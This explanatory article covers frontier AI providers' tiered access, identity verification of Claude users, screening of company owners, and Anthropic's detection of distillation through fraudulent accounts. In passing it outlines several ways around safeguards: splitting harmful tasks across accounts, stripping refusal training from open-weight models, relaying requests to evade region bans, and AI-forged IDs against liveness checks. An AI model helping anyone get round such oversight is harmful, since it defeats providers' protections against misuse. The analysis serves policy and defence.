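# How frontier AI providers verify users, grant tiered access and respond to jailbreak attempts

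## Why AI companies check who is using a model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that run the most capable AI models increasingly decide what a model will do based on who is using it. They can treat customers differently because they keep the models on their own computers and provide access over the internet. A security firm that has passed a background check, for example, may get help that the provider's models would refuse to give an unverified user. This practice, usually called tiered access, relies on identity checks, contracts and automated monitoring. Providers expanded it quickly in 2026, largely because models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

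A penetration tester and a criminal can both ask a model to "show that this flaw can be exploited". The tester, whom a company pays to attack its systems so that it can repair them, needs the demonstration to tell whether the flaw must be fixed immediately or can wait. The criminal wants to use the flaw. Security people call such work dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even clearer example, the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may lead to a patch or to a break-in. Adding "I have permission" doesn't show which kind of user sent the request, since the criminal can type that too.

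Refusing both people would fail the tester. To help the tester without also helping the criminal, a provider needs evidence from outside the text: who the sender is, who employs them, who owns the system under attack, and what else the account has asked for. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI as shifting its focus away from restricting what its models can do and toward verifying who gets the sensitive capabilities.

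### Know-your-customer checks, from banks to AI

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. A $9,000 deposit looks the same whether the money came from selling bread or selling drugs, so the law requires banks to find out about the depositor, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how this works in the United States. The bank identifies the customer, verifies the details and, if the customer is a company, looks for its beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over it or hold at least 25 percent of it. The bank also looks harder at customers it judges risky, keeps monitoring them, and reports suspicious activity to the government. These further steps can catch what an initial identity check misses, such as a criminal who owns a genuine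 company or a customer who starts laundering money after opening an account.

The banking record also shows how such checks go wrong. Egan and Heim write that from 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules and few banks complied, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to change. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

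KYC proposals for AI first focused on computing power. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI when Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that the US government require it of compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train models. The requirement would cover only customers using more than a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggested about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would affect a handful of customers. The provider would verify each of these customers and its owners, check them against government lists, and report high-risk cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) later proposed a stricter version, in which cloud companies would have to log usage under unique identities and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone unverified.

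Checks designed for companies that rent out computers do not carry over unchanged to companies that serve finished models. A compute provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, because it bills for them. It does not need to see the customer's code or data, and some providers design their systems so that they cannot. Egan and Heim therefore based their scheme on chip-hours, and it covers developing models but not running them. A company that serves a model, by contrast, receives the words of every request and generates the reply, so it can stop one answer without interrupting the rest of the customer's work.

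Training a frontier model takes an enormous and visible amount of computation, which makes it convenient to set a threshold for checks. A company providing access to a model cannot exempt small customers in the same way, because one short answer about one flaw may be enough to do damage. Users can also do something similar to financial structuring, by breaking a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts or several companies' models.

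### The controls a request meets

Users need an account to send requests to most hosted models. The account gives the provider an email address or phone number, a network address and, if the user pays, card details. The provider can use these to link a user's requests and block further access. They are weak evidence of who the user is, because the card may be stolen or the login bought from someone else.

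Identity verification goes further by matching a person to a government document, often with a live selfie. It would establish the tester's real name, but not that the tester still works for the security firm, that the target's owner agreed to the test, or that the person who showed the passport is the one now typing. For Daybreak, its program for vetted security customers, OpenAI asks applicants for identification and a professional use case, but it acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

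The customer's plan and contract come next. A contract can name permitted uses, restrict which employees may log in, and make a company answerable for what they do. But the provider gets only a promise about future conduct. Egan and Heim noted the same weakness in their own proposal, because a compute provider can collect statements of planned use but has difficulty verifying them.

All of this determines which model version the customer can reach. Withholding a model is a blunt but strong control, because nobody can jailbreak a model they can't query. Microsoft does this with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model it released in July 2026 only for use inside MDASH, its system for scanning code with many models at once. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that the model, tested alone, scored zero on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. Within MDASH, it helped raise the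 system's score on another benchmark, CyberGym, from 88.4 to 95.95 percent. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), CyberGym measures whether a model can produce working demonstrations that known flaws are exploitable, which is almost word for word what the tester requested. The capability that needed guarding therefore belonged to the whole system, and restricting access to the model alone would have missed part of it. Any such restriction also shuts out some legitimate users, whatever they meant to ask.

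The text of the request matters only at this stage. The developer uses refusal training to teach the model to decline harmful requests, and OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious one. The model has only the conversation and whatever context the provider supplies, so it cannot check with the tester's client. For ambiguous requests, the developer has to choose between refusing some legitimate users and helping some malicious ones. Microsoft chose caution for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, warning that the model's safeguards may intervene even when the user has a legitimate defensive goal.

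Safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems, check the request or the reply and can block it, flag it or send it to a less capable model. The provider can tune them without retraining the main model and set them differently for different customers. The identity check helps testers here because OpenAI reduces classifier-based refusals for defenders it has approved, though it still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. But a classifier also works from text, so it will sometimes stop honest people and miss dishonest ones.

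Providers also do not expect refusals to hold against every attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* gives an example of the standard a riskier model must meet before release. On a biological weapons test, at least 80 percent of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. The minimum drops to 40 percent when testers apply a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta may set higher minimums for more dangerous models, but a company that accepts these has good reason to want controls beyond refusals.

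Logging and review let the provider look for patterns across many requests that no single message would reveal. A tester might ask about one client's software for the length of a contract, while a criminal might ask about one victim after another. But review often happens after the model has answered, and it misses whatever the user did through other accounts. It also depends on stored records. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and outputs and so cannot review them later.

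Suspension is the last resort. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) provides for revoking the accounts involved in a serious incident and for temporarily shutting down a system if running it would unjustifiably raise the risk. Closing an account stops further requests from it, but the user keeps the answers already given and may return the next day under another name.

### What a provider knows about each kind of customer

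How much these controls can do depends heavily on the type of account. The table shows what providers usually ask for, though some ask for more or less.

| Customer | What the provider usually has | Whom it can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Free user | An email address or phone number, a network address, the conversations | Often nobody it can name; it can close the account |
| Paying individual | The same, plus card and billing details, and sometimes an identity document | The account holder, if the details are genuine |
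| Developer | Billing details and all traffic sent under the developer's key, but often not the names of the app's own users | The developer, who accepted the terms of use |
| Enterprise | A registered company, a signed contract, administrators, often a separate login for each employee | The company, which can trace and discipline the employee |

Suspicious requests are harder to trace when they come through a developer's app. Developers build their own products on a provider's model and reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A suspicious request may come from the developer or from any of the thousands of people using the app. The provider can cut off the whole app, or it can ask the developer to identify the person responsible. The second option works only if the developer knows who its users are.

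An enterprise can do some of the checking itself. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives selected organizations a Gemini model specialized for security, requires participants to authenticate each user, use phishing-resistant multi-factor login, and track what employees do with the model. Only internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams may have access, and the organization may not share or resell that access. A provider could hardly ask this of a person working alone. A company also has assets and a reputation to lose. Google's conditions cover individual logins because even a reputable employer can have a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

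The arrangement is hardest on independent researchers, who may be as skilled and honest as anyone on a corporate team but have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI has offered individuals automated identity verification since February 2026, and Anthropic takes applications for its own verification program.

### Practice at other providers, and models outside their control

As of December 2026, Google and Microsoft publish more specific rules on vetted access than Meta and xAI. Google launched Fairwind on September 2, giving priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, counted more than 650 partners. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks their security history and ethical record. Microsoft limits MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to selected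 MDASH customers it has reviewed and approved. In its framework, Meta describes making dual-use cyber capabilities available to "qualified and trusted customers where appropriate" and names its Llama Defender program as one route. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reported a commercial restriction on Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October. The model is available through Meta's API and its coding product, Muse Code, and Muse Code subscribers get the fuller version. xAI's framework of June 30 allows the company to reserve full functionality for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. The previous year's version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), was more specific about who might qualify, naming outside safety auditors and large enterprise customers under contract. Providers revise these rules often,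 so their current pages may differ from this account.

AI companies have no common standard for deciding who gets access to a model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published in June 2026 by the British defense think tank RUSI, traces the practice of restricting access to 2019, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages and shared it with chosen partners. RUSI found that each laboratory was still setting its own terms in 2026. It asked who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied the access they want.

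None of these provider controls applies to an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own hardware, where there is no account to verify and no provider to read the logs or suspend users. Meta released such a model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as built to run locally, under a permissive license. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove that training by retraining the model, so Meta's framework instructs its evaluators to assume that adversaries will do this to an open-weight model. A company that hosts an open model for others can add its own checks, but these apply only to people who use that host.

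How much this weakens access control depends on how far open models trail closed ones. RUSI judged in June that the gap had narrowed sharply and that some open releases were approaching the frontier on cybersecurity tests, although closed models were still better at the deepest reasoning about exploits. In February, OpenAI had predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and cited this as a reason to give defenders access to its own models first. Flynn makes a similar case for Fairwind, arguing that it gives defenders time to harden their systems before attackers get the same capabilities. On that reasoning, vetting gives defenders a head start over attackers, and how long it lasts depends partly on what other companies release.

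## Identity checks on individual Claude accounts

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government ID and a live selfie. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying the checks applied to "a small number of cases" in which an account's activity looked fraudulent or abusive. By late October, people with Russian passports were complaining that Anthropic had suspended their accounts as soon as they completed the check. One of them lived in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available.

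### How the check works

Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes the procedure. Anthropic has revised the page several times, and the steps given here are those of November 2026.

A user may see the verification prompt when trying to use certain capabilities, during what Anthropic calls "routine platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. In June, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described the trigger more narrowly, writing that the checks concerned a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. The Miami Herald noted that the written policy is broader, and a routine check could reach someone who has done nothing suspicious. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* also reported that some requests come from spot checks. Anthropic does not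 list the signals that lead it to flag an account, so a user who gets the prompt may not know why.

The user needs a physical, unexpired government photo ID, such as a passport, a driver's license or a national identity card. Anthropic accepts these from most countries. It rejects scans and photocopies, student and employee cards, temporary paper IDs, and the digital licenses that some governments issue for phones. The user also needs a phone with a camera. In June a computer's webcam was also accepted, but the current instructions list only a phone.

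Persona, a San Francisco company that checks identities for other businesses, runs the check. The user selects the region that issued their ID, photographs the ID and, if asked, takes a live selfie. Persona's software compares the selfie with the photo on the ID and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera (liveness detection).

Persona then keeps the ID and the selfie. Anthropic says that it does not copy or store the images, but it can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is also legally the data controller, meaning it decides how the personal data may be used and how long it is kept. A user with a complaint about the data therefore has a claim on Anthropic.

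Many checks fail for mundane reasons, such as a blurred photo, an expired document or a system failure. Users get several attempts and can try a different document. If those fail, they can write to Anthropic through a help form.

Anthropic can ban an account even after its user passes the identity check. The June version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed four reasons for banning an account after verification: repeated violations of the usage policy, violations of the terms of service, use by someone under 18, and "account creation from an unsupported location". The November version mentions only repeated violations of the usage policy or the terms. Anthropic still enforces its location rules, so the shorter list gives banned users less information but doesn't make a ban less likely. Users who think a ban was a mistake can submit an appeal form to the company's Safeguards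 team.

Appeals seldom succeed. Anthropic reported receiving 52,000 in the second half of 2025 and overturning 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of appeals. For the first half of 2026, ASI 启示录's *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* cites the company's transparency report for totals of 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, or almost 11 percent of appeals. These figures cover every kind of ban, and Anthropic does not separate those that followed an ID check. They also don't measure how often the company is wrong, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one, and an honest user may give up. Still, 42,000 reversals in six months mean that wrongful bans are common enough for the appeal process to matter.

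### The July 2026 privacy policy

Anthropic began the checks almost three months before a privacy policy describing them took effect on July 8. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the new version covers the consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro and Max) but not Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform, whose customers have commercial contracts. Those customers may face separate checks on the organization and its owners.

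The policy has a new category called verification data. ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new text shows that it includes an image of the identity document, the information printed on it, the selfie (a photo or video), and a face template, a set of measurements that software uses to match one picture of a face with another. Anthropic lists these as data it collects even though it says it does not store the images, probably because a data controller has to declare what a vendor collects on its behalf.

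Shihipar defended the change as a benefit to flagged users, who would otherwise lose their accounts but now get a chance to verify and keep them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The strength of this argument depends on why the account was flagged. A passport helps a real person rebut the suspicion that one operator is running the account along with hundreds of others, but it does not address suspicion about what the user asked Claude to do. The document may also give Anthropic a new reason to ban the user.

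The dates do not support a June rumor that tied the checks to a US export order, which had just barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine, for instance, suggested that Anthropic might want the IDs to make the models available again, a reasonable guess because the company would have to check nationality to serve only Americans. But Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two saved copies of the help page, and the April 13 copy, from two months before the order, lists the same triggers and vendor. PPC Land dates the new privacy policy to June 8, also before the order, and Shihipar called the policy "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". By the time the policy took effect, the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported.

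### The Russian passport complaints

The October complaints appeared on Reddit, X and Telegram, and Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected them on October 29. The best-known came from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who paid for Claude and used it for work. He said that Anthropic blocked him without explanation immediately after he uploaded his Russian international passport, two days after charging him for another month. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported much the same. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team wrote that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations on his account and that staff had confirmed the finding, but did not name the violations. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026)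 cautioned that nobody had confirmed that the letter was genuine, and that no independently verified evidence showed that nationality alone caused the bans.

Anthropic has confirmed only that it checks some users through Persona and may ban accounts afterward. When Meduza published its article, the company had not commented on the Russian complaints or said whether it treats a Russian passport as a reason for suspension.

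Some of the evidence suggests that Anthropic isn't banning all Russian citizens. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentioned people who had verified with Russian driver's licenses. Meduza found that some holders of Chinese passports had passed, although Anthropic doesn't serve China either. Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* counted this as the third wave of Russian complaints in 2026. In that article, the lawyer Yuri Brisov argued that Anthropic had no special program against Russians. He thought a worldwide campaign against irregular accounts was affecting them indirectly, because people in Russia have to use VPNs, which hide their location, and pay through intermediaries.

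Brisov's explanation fits users inside Russia, and The Insider judged from the comments that one of the two main complainants was in Russia. It does not obviously fit the subscriber in New Zealand. If he left nothing out, his case is the hardest to explain without assuming his passport played a role. A passport could also be one signal among several, which would explain why only some Russians pass.

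Appeals have had mixed results. Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a man who used Claude from Russia through a VPN and lost his account right after showing his passport. He appealed, and Anthropic's Safeguards team restored the account about three hours later. The company refunded $78.97 for the rest of his subscription, and he paid $100 to subscribe again. Anthropic had thus reinstated someone who said he was connecting from a country it does not serve. The other complainant in The Insider's report appealed without success.

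A month later, Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reported a much larger figure. Ivan Kopylov, the technical lead of the Russian company MWS AI, estimated that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had met restrictions, ranging from a request for ID to a complete block. Fewer than 5 percent of those asked to verify had passed. UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* reported that MWS AI had based this on talks with market participants, social media posts and a survey of people who pay for AI services. These methods are rough, since people who have lost an account are the most likely to post about it, and Anthropic has not confirmed the number. Even if it is about right, it would not show discrimination by passport, because Russia is an unsupported country and enforcing the location rule would produce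 the same result.

### Nationality, residence and location

Anthropic's consumer terms require users to comply with its Supported Regions Policy, which restricts access by location. Meduza found no restriction by nationality or citizenship in the company's published list of supported countries. In a 2025 help page, Anthropic said that its Pro plan was only for people "physically located" in a supported place, and that logging in required a phone number from one.

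A company can apply three different tests here, and each needs its own evidence:

| Test | Question | Usual evidence | Result for a Russian citizen on a visa in New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where is the user now? | Network address, phone number | Passes |
| Residence | Where does the user live? | Visa, residence permit, proof of address | Passes, unless only permanent residents count |
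| Nationality | Which country is the user a citizen of? | Passport | Fails, if the company excludes Russians |

A passport is good evidence of nationality but poor evidence of where someone lives or is currently located, since millions of people live outside the country that issued theirs. A driver's license is better evidence of residence, but people keep old licenses when they move. A network address shows where a connection enters the open internet, though the person using it may be somewhere else. AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* is a first-person account by a user who always reached Claude from the same Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card. Both countries are supported, but Anthropic closed his account on October 1 without asking for an ID.

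A company that distrusts network addresses might infer that a user with a Russian passport and a possible VPN is in Russia. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it does this, but such a rule would fit Meduza's description of the bans, which affected Russians abroad who had no residency permit in another country. These users have few ways to show where they live. The examples of accepted documents do not include visas, and the instructions do not mention any way to submit proof of address. Their first opportunity to explain may be the appeal, after the account has been banned.

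Anthropic's revised Supported Regions Policy took effect on November 12, and some Russian media reported it as a new ban on Russians. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* disputed this, noting that Anthropic described the text as a clarification of rules from 2025. The policy excludes organizations registered in unsupported countries, wherever their staff are. It does not exclude people for their citizenship alone, so a Russian who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company may use Claude. By that standard, the subscriber in New Zealand should have kept his account unless he worked for a Russian organization, and his passport would not have shown his employer.

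### Privacy objections and the company's replies

Many users objected to the check itself because, unlike a password, a face can't be changed after a leak. Illinois law treats face geometry as biometric data, and The Next Web notes that companies collecting it there without proper consent risk penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook settled a class action under the same law for $650 million in 2021.

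Whether users consent freely is debatable. The policy introduces the collection of verification data with the words "if you choose to do so", but someone who relies on Claude for work and may lose their account by refusing has a choice only in a narrow sense.

In February 2026, the messaging platform Discord announced tests of Persona's age checks, then dropped them after users objected. Some had noticed that Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, had invested in Persona. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose surveillance technology US immigration authorities use. Researchers then found Persona's code on a server authorized for US government use. Roughly 2,500 files were accessible there, according to The Next Web. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* describes the material as front-end code, which runs in a website visitor's browser.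 Neither outlet reports that the material included passports. Persona fixed the problem, dismissed Discord users' concerns as "conspiracies" and said it did not work with federal agencies.

The exposed files are a better reason for concern than Persona's link to Thiel. They show a lapse at a company whose business is keeping identity documents safe, though they do not show that Persona lost anyone's ID. Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic, which troubles some users further, but investing does not give a fund access to customers' documents, and no published evidence suggests that Thiel or his fund has seen any.

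Anthropic replies that it uses the data only to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations. It says it does not train models on the data or share it for marketing, and that its contracts limit what its partners may do with it. It makes an exception for valid legal demands, so a court or agency could obtain the records. Users cannot verify most of this, and the help page has become vaguer in places. In June, Anthropic wrote that the data stayed between the user, Persona and itself. By November, it had replaced Persona's name in that sentence with "our fraud prevention partners". It had also removed a sentence stating that Persona had to delete data within limits set by Anthropic and the law. Neither version gave a number of days for deletion.

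Anthropic's age checks are less intrusive. Another vendor, Yoti, runs them and deletes the selfie and any document images as soon as it has checked the user's age. Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Identity checks could not work in exactly the same way, because someone reviewing a contested ban may need to see the document. But Anthropic could publish how long Persona keeps the images of users who pass and never appeal, and there is little reason to keep those images for long.

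### What an ID check proves

When the check works, it shows that someone whose face matched a genuine-looking document completed it on a particular day. This helps against bulk fraud, because a person who opens a hundred accounts under invented names needs a hundred documents and matching faces. A provider can also close several accounts at once if it traces them to one person.

The identity check does not show what a user intends to do, since a criminal can have a valid passport. Anthropic therefore asks applicants to its separate program for security professionals about their work as well as their identity.

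Forged documents have become cheaper and better. Kumari's *How generative AI is weakening digital trust in financial services sector* summarized a 2026 report by the security company Check Point on AI-made identities. A Check Point executive cited the case of OnlyFake, whose operator admitted selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents from the United States and about 56 other countries. Buyers used them to pass checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Other tools put a false face into a live verification session or replace the camera feed with a fabricated video. Anthropic's requirement of a physical document and a live selfie stops someone who only uploads a picture of a fake, but these tools target the live step.

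The same executive said that trained experts recognized AI-generated faces only 41 percent of the time, and the general public about 30 percent. These figures matter most for appeals, where a person may have to judge the images, and matter less for Persona's software, which can examine details that people miss. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming its customers, and its examples come from finance. Persona's error rate on Claude accounts is not public, so nobody outside the two companies knows how many forgeries get through.

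Kumari also describes a trade on Telegram in bank, fintech and cryptocurrency accounts that have already passed identity checks, so a fraudster may not need a forgery. Claude has a similar problem. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* described "transfer station" services, which relay requests from users in China through Claude accounts held overseas. The account holder may pass an ID check honestly while someone else sends the requests. Anthropic therefore looks for other signs, such as a computer's time zone that does not fit the account. These signs can catch what the ID check misses, but they can also mislead, since a traveler's laptop may show the wrong time zone too.

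Users can sometimes regain access simply by registering a new account. Roman Dushkin, who runs a Russian technology company, told Kommersant that one of his employees did this after losing access to Claude, then went back to work. Dushkin still had his own account and thought this might be because he had never submitted any documents.

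## How companies are verified and their owners screened

In April 2025, OpenAI began requesting identity documents from some business customers, developers who use its models through its API. Anthropic asked individual Claude users for theirs a year later. Developers that completed OpenAI's check, called Verified Organization, could use its most advanced models and some additional features.

### OpenAI's organization verification

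At first, OpenAI checked a person more than a company. Someone from the organization presented a government ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify only one organization within 90 days, and that some organizations might not qualify. OpenAI had recently announced that it would remove some accounts in China and North Korea. It said the check was meant to reduce unsafe use of its models, as Singh wrote in Business Standard. Forrester, in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, expected the check to help OpenAI block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organization.

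The 90-day limit made bulk registration slow. One person could vouch for about four organizations a year, so getting a hundred verified accounts in a year required roughly 25 people or 25 convincing forgeries.

By August 2026, OpenAI had split verification into a business check and an identity check. A product may require either or both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. For the business check, the applicant gives the organization's legal name, address and intended use of OpenAI's services, and sometimes a tax or registration number and proof of authority to act for it. OpenAI may compare the answers with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening". The identity check is similar to Claude's and requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, which can show that a foreigner lives in a supported country.

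OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organization, a stricter limit than before, and may block access if someone tries to verify more. A freelancer who sets up API accounts for several clients can therefore verify only one of them.

An organization that fails OpenAI's verification keeps the access it already had, which is a milder outcome than the bans some Claude users received. But OpenAI does not manually override results or give details about individual decisions, so a company with unusual paperwork may never learn why it failed. Passing does not guarantee access, because some models and programs require a separate review.

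These checks can establish that a company exists and that a real person represents it, but they may not reveal who controls it. For example, a Chinese technology group that opens a subsidiary in Singapore can supply a genuine company name, registration number and passport. OpenAI does not list ownership information among the things applicants should prepare, though its risk screening may cover owners.

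### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both American companies confirmed the sales. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, which names firms that the US government accuses of ties to China's military. The Next Web's summary of the investigation, *The Singapore side door*, stressed that the sales were legal. Export controls applied to particular entities and places, and neither the 1260H list nor any other rule barred all Chinese-owned firms from using American models.

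A Singapore address is weak evidence that a company is hiding something. Ang (2026) wrote in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that the country has spent decades presenting itself as trustworthy to all sides. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both opened applied AI labs there within the past year, and Tencent had increased its investment. A provider that refused every Singapore company with Chinese connections would turn away many ordinary businesses.

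OpenAI defended its sales to some Chinese-owned companies, telling the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It blocks direct access from mainland China but serves these companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse.

OpenAI had already acted against one of the three groups. In June, it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, which means using its models' answers to train a rival model. It reported the activity to the US government. The public learned of this only in July, after the newspaper contacted OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*.

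Google replied that its AI services were available in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. It conceded that geographic limits alone would not stop a determined user. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond. Alibaba has separately asked a US court to remove it from the 1260H list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious".

The suspension can support either side of the argument over these sales. OpenAI knew which customers to cut off because they had signed up under names it could link to Alibaba, which is the benefit of serving such companies openly. But it acted only after the suspicious use had begun, and the users kept the answers they had collected. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese firms should not be able to use the most advanced models from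 any location.

### Tracing an owner through a chain of companies

Ten months earlier, Anthropic had adopted a rule close to McGuire's position. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025) announced that Anthropic would refuse companies controlled from countries where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such countries.

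Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary would have trouble resisting. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build military applications or to train competing models. RTÉ reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

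The rule is hard to apply because owners often hold a company through other companies. Suppose a Singapore software firm applies for an account. A holding company in a third country owns 60 percent of it, and local investors own the rest. A Beijing company owns 60 percent of the holding company. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Beijing company an indirect share of

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36 percent.

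By that calculation, the Singapore firm is below Anthropic's 50 percent threshold. But the Beijing company can normally choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the Singapore firm's directors, so the Beijing company can control the firm with a claim on only about a third of its profits.

If the Beijing company also buys 20 percent of the Singapore firm directly from the local investors, its total share rises to 36 + 20 = 56 percent, which is above the threshold. A provider that looked only at the firm's immediate shareholders would see a 20 percent Chinese stake and might approve the account.

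The result also depends on which test the provider uses. Banks use a lower threshold of 25 percent, as does the government's 2024 proposal for cloud companies. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 is based instead on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The table shows the result of each test for the original chain, which has a 36 percent indirect share.

| Test | What counts | Result for the Singapore firm |
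|---|---|---|
| Business registration | The company exists and its details match the records | Passes |
| Bank-style ownership test | A stake of at least 25 percent, or substantial control | The provider must identify who is behind the 36 percent stake |
| Anthropic's 50 percent line | More than 50 percent, direct or indirect | Passes if the provider multiplies the stakes |
| Anthropic's broader control rule | Ownership that gives control to an unsupported country | Probably fails |
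| Commerce Department rule | Headquarters of the company or its ultimate parent | Counts as a Chinese-headquartered customer |

Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it calculates indirect ownership, but the broader wording about control would let it reject the firm anyway. The 50 percent test covers only owners that are companies headquartered in China, so it would not exclude a Singapore company wholly owned by a Chinese citizen who lives there.

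The provider needs the shareholder records of each company in the chain to apply any of these tests except the first. The Singapore firm's records would list the holding company. The provider would then have to look up the holding company's owners in another country's records, which may be private or out of date. It could ask the applicant for a signed statement of ownership, but an applicant that wants to hide its parent can lie. Even an accurate statement can become outdated when ownership changes, so the provider has to repeat the check.

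### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Ownership screening works only on customers that apply under their own names. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude through false accounts to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

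Distillation is an ordinary training method in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. AI companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does this without permission saves some of the cost of developing the strong model's abilities itself. Anthropic warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

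| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordination of tools |

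Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer could legitimately have that many, so a provider checking accounts one by one might notice nothing. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies based on network addresses, technical data attached to requests, and in some cases evidence from other firms that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's data to public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic said it was highly confident in these findings but did not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, and it used the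 announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

Anthropic discovered the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Such an operation can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

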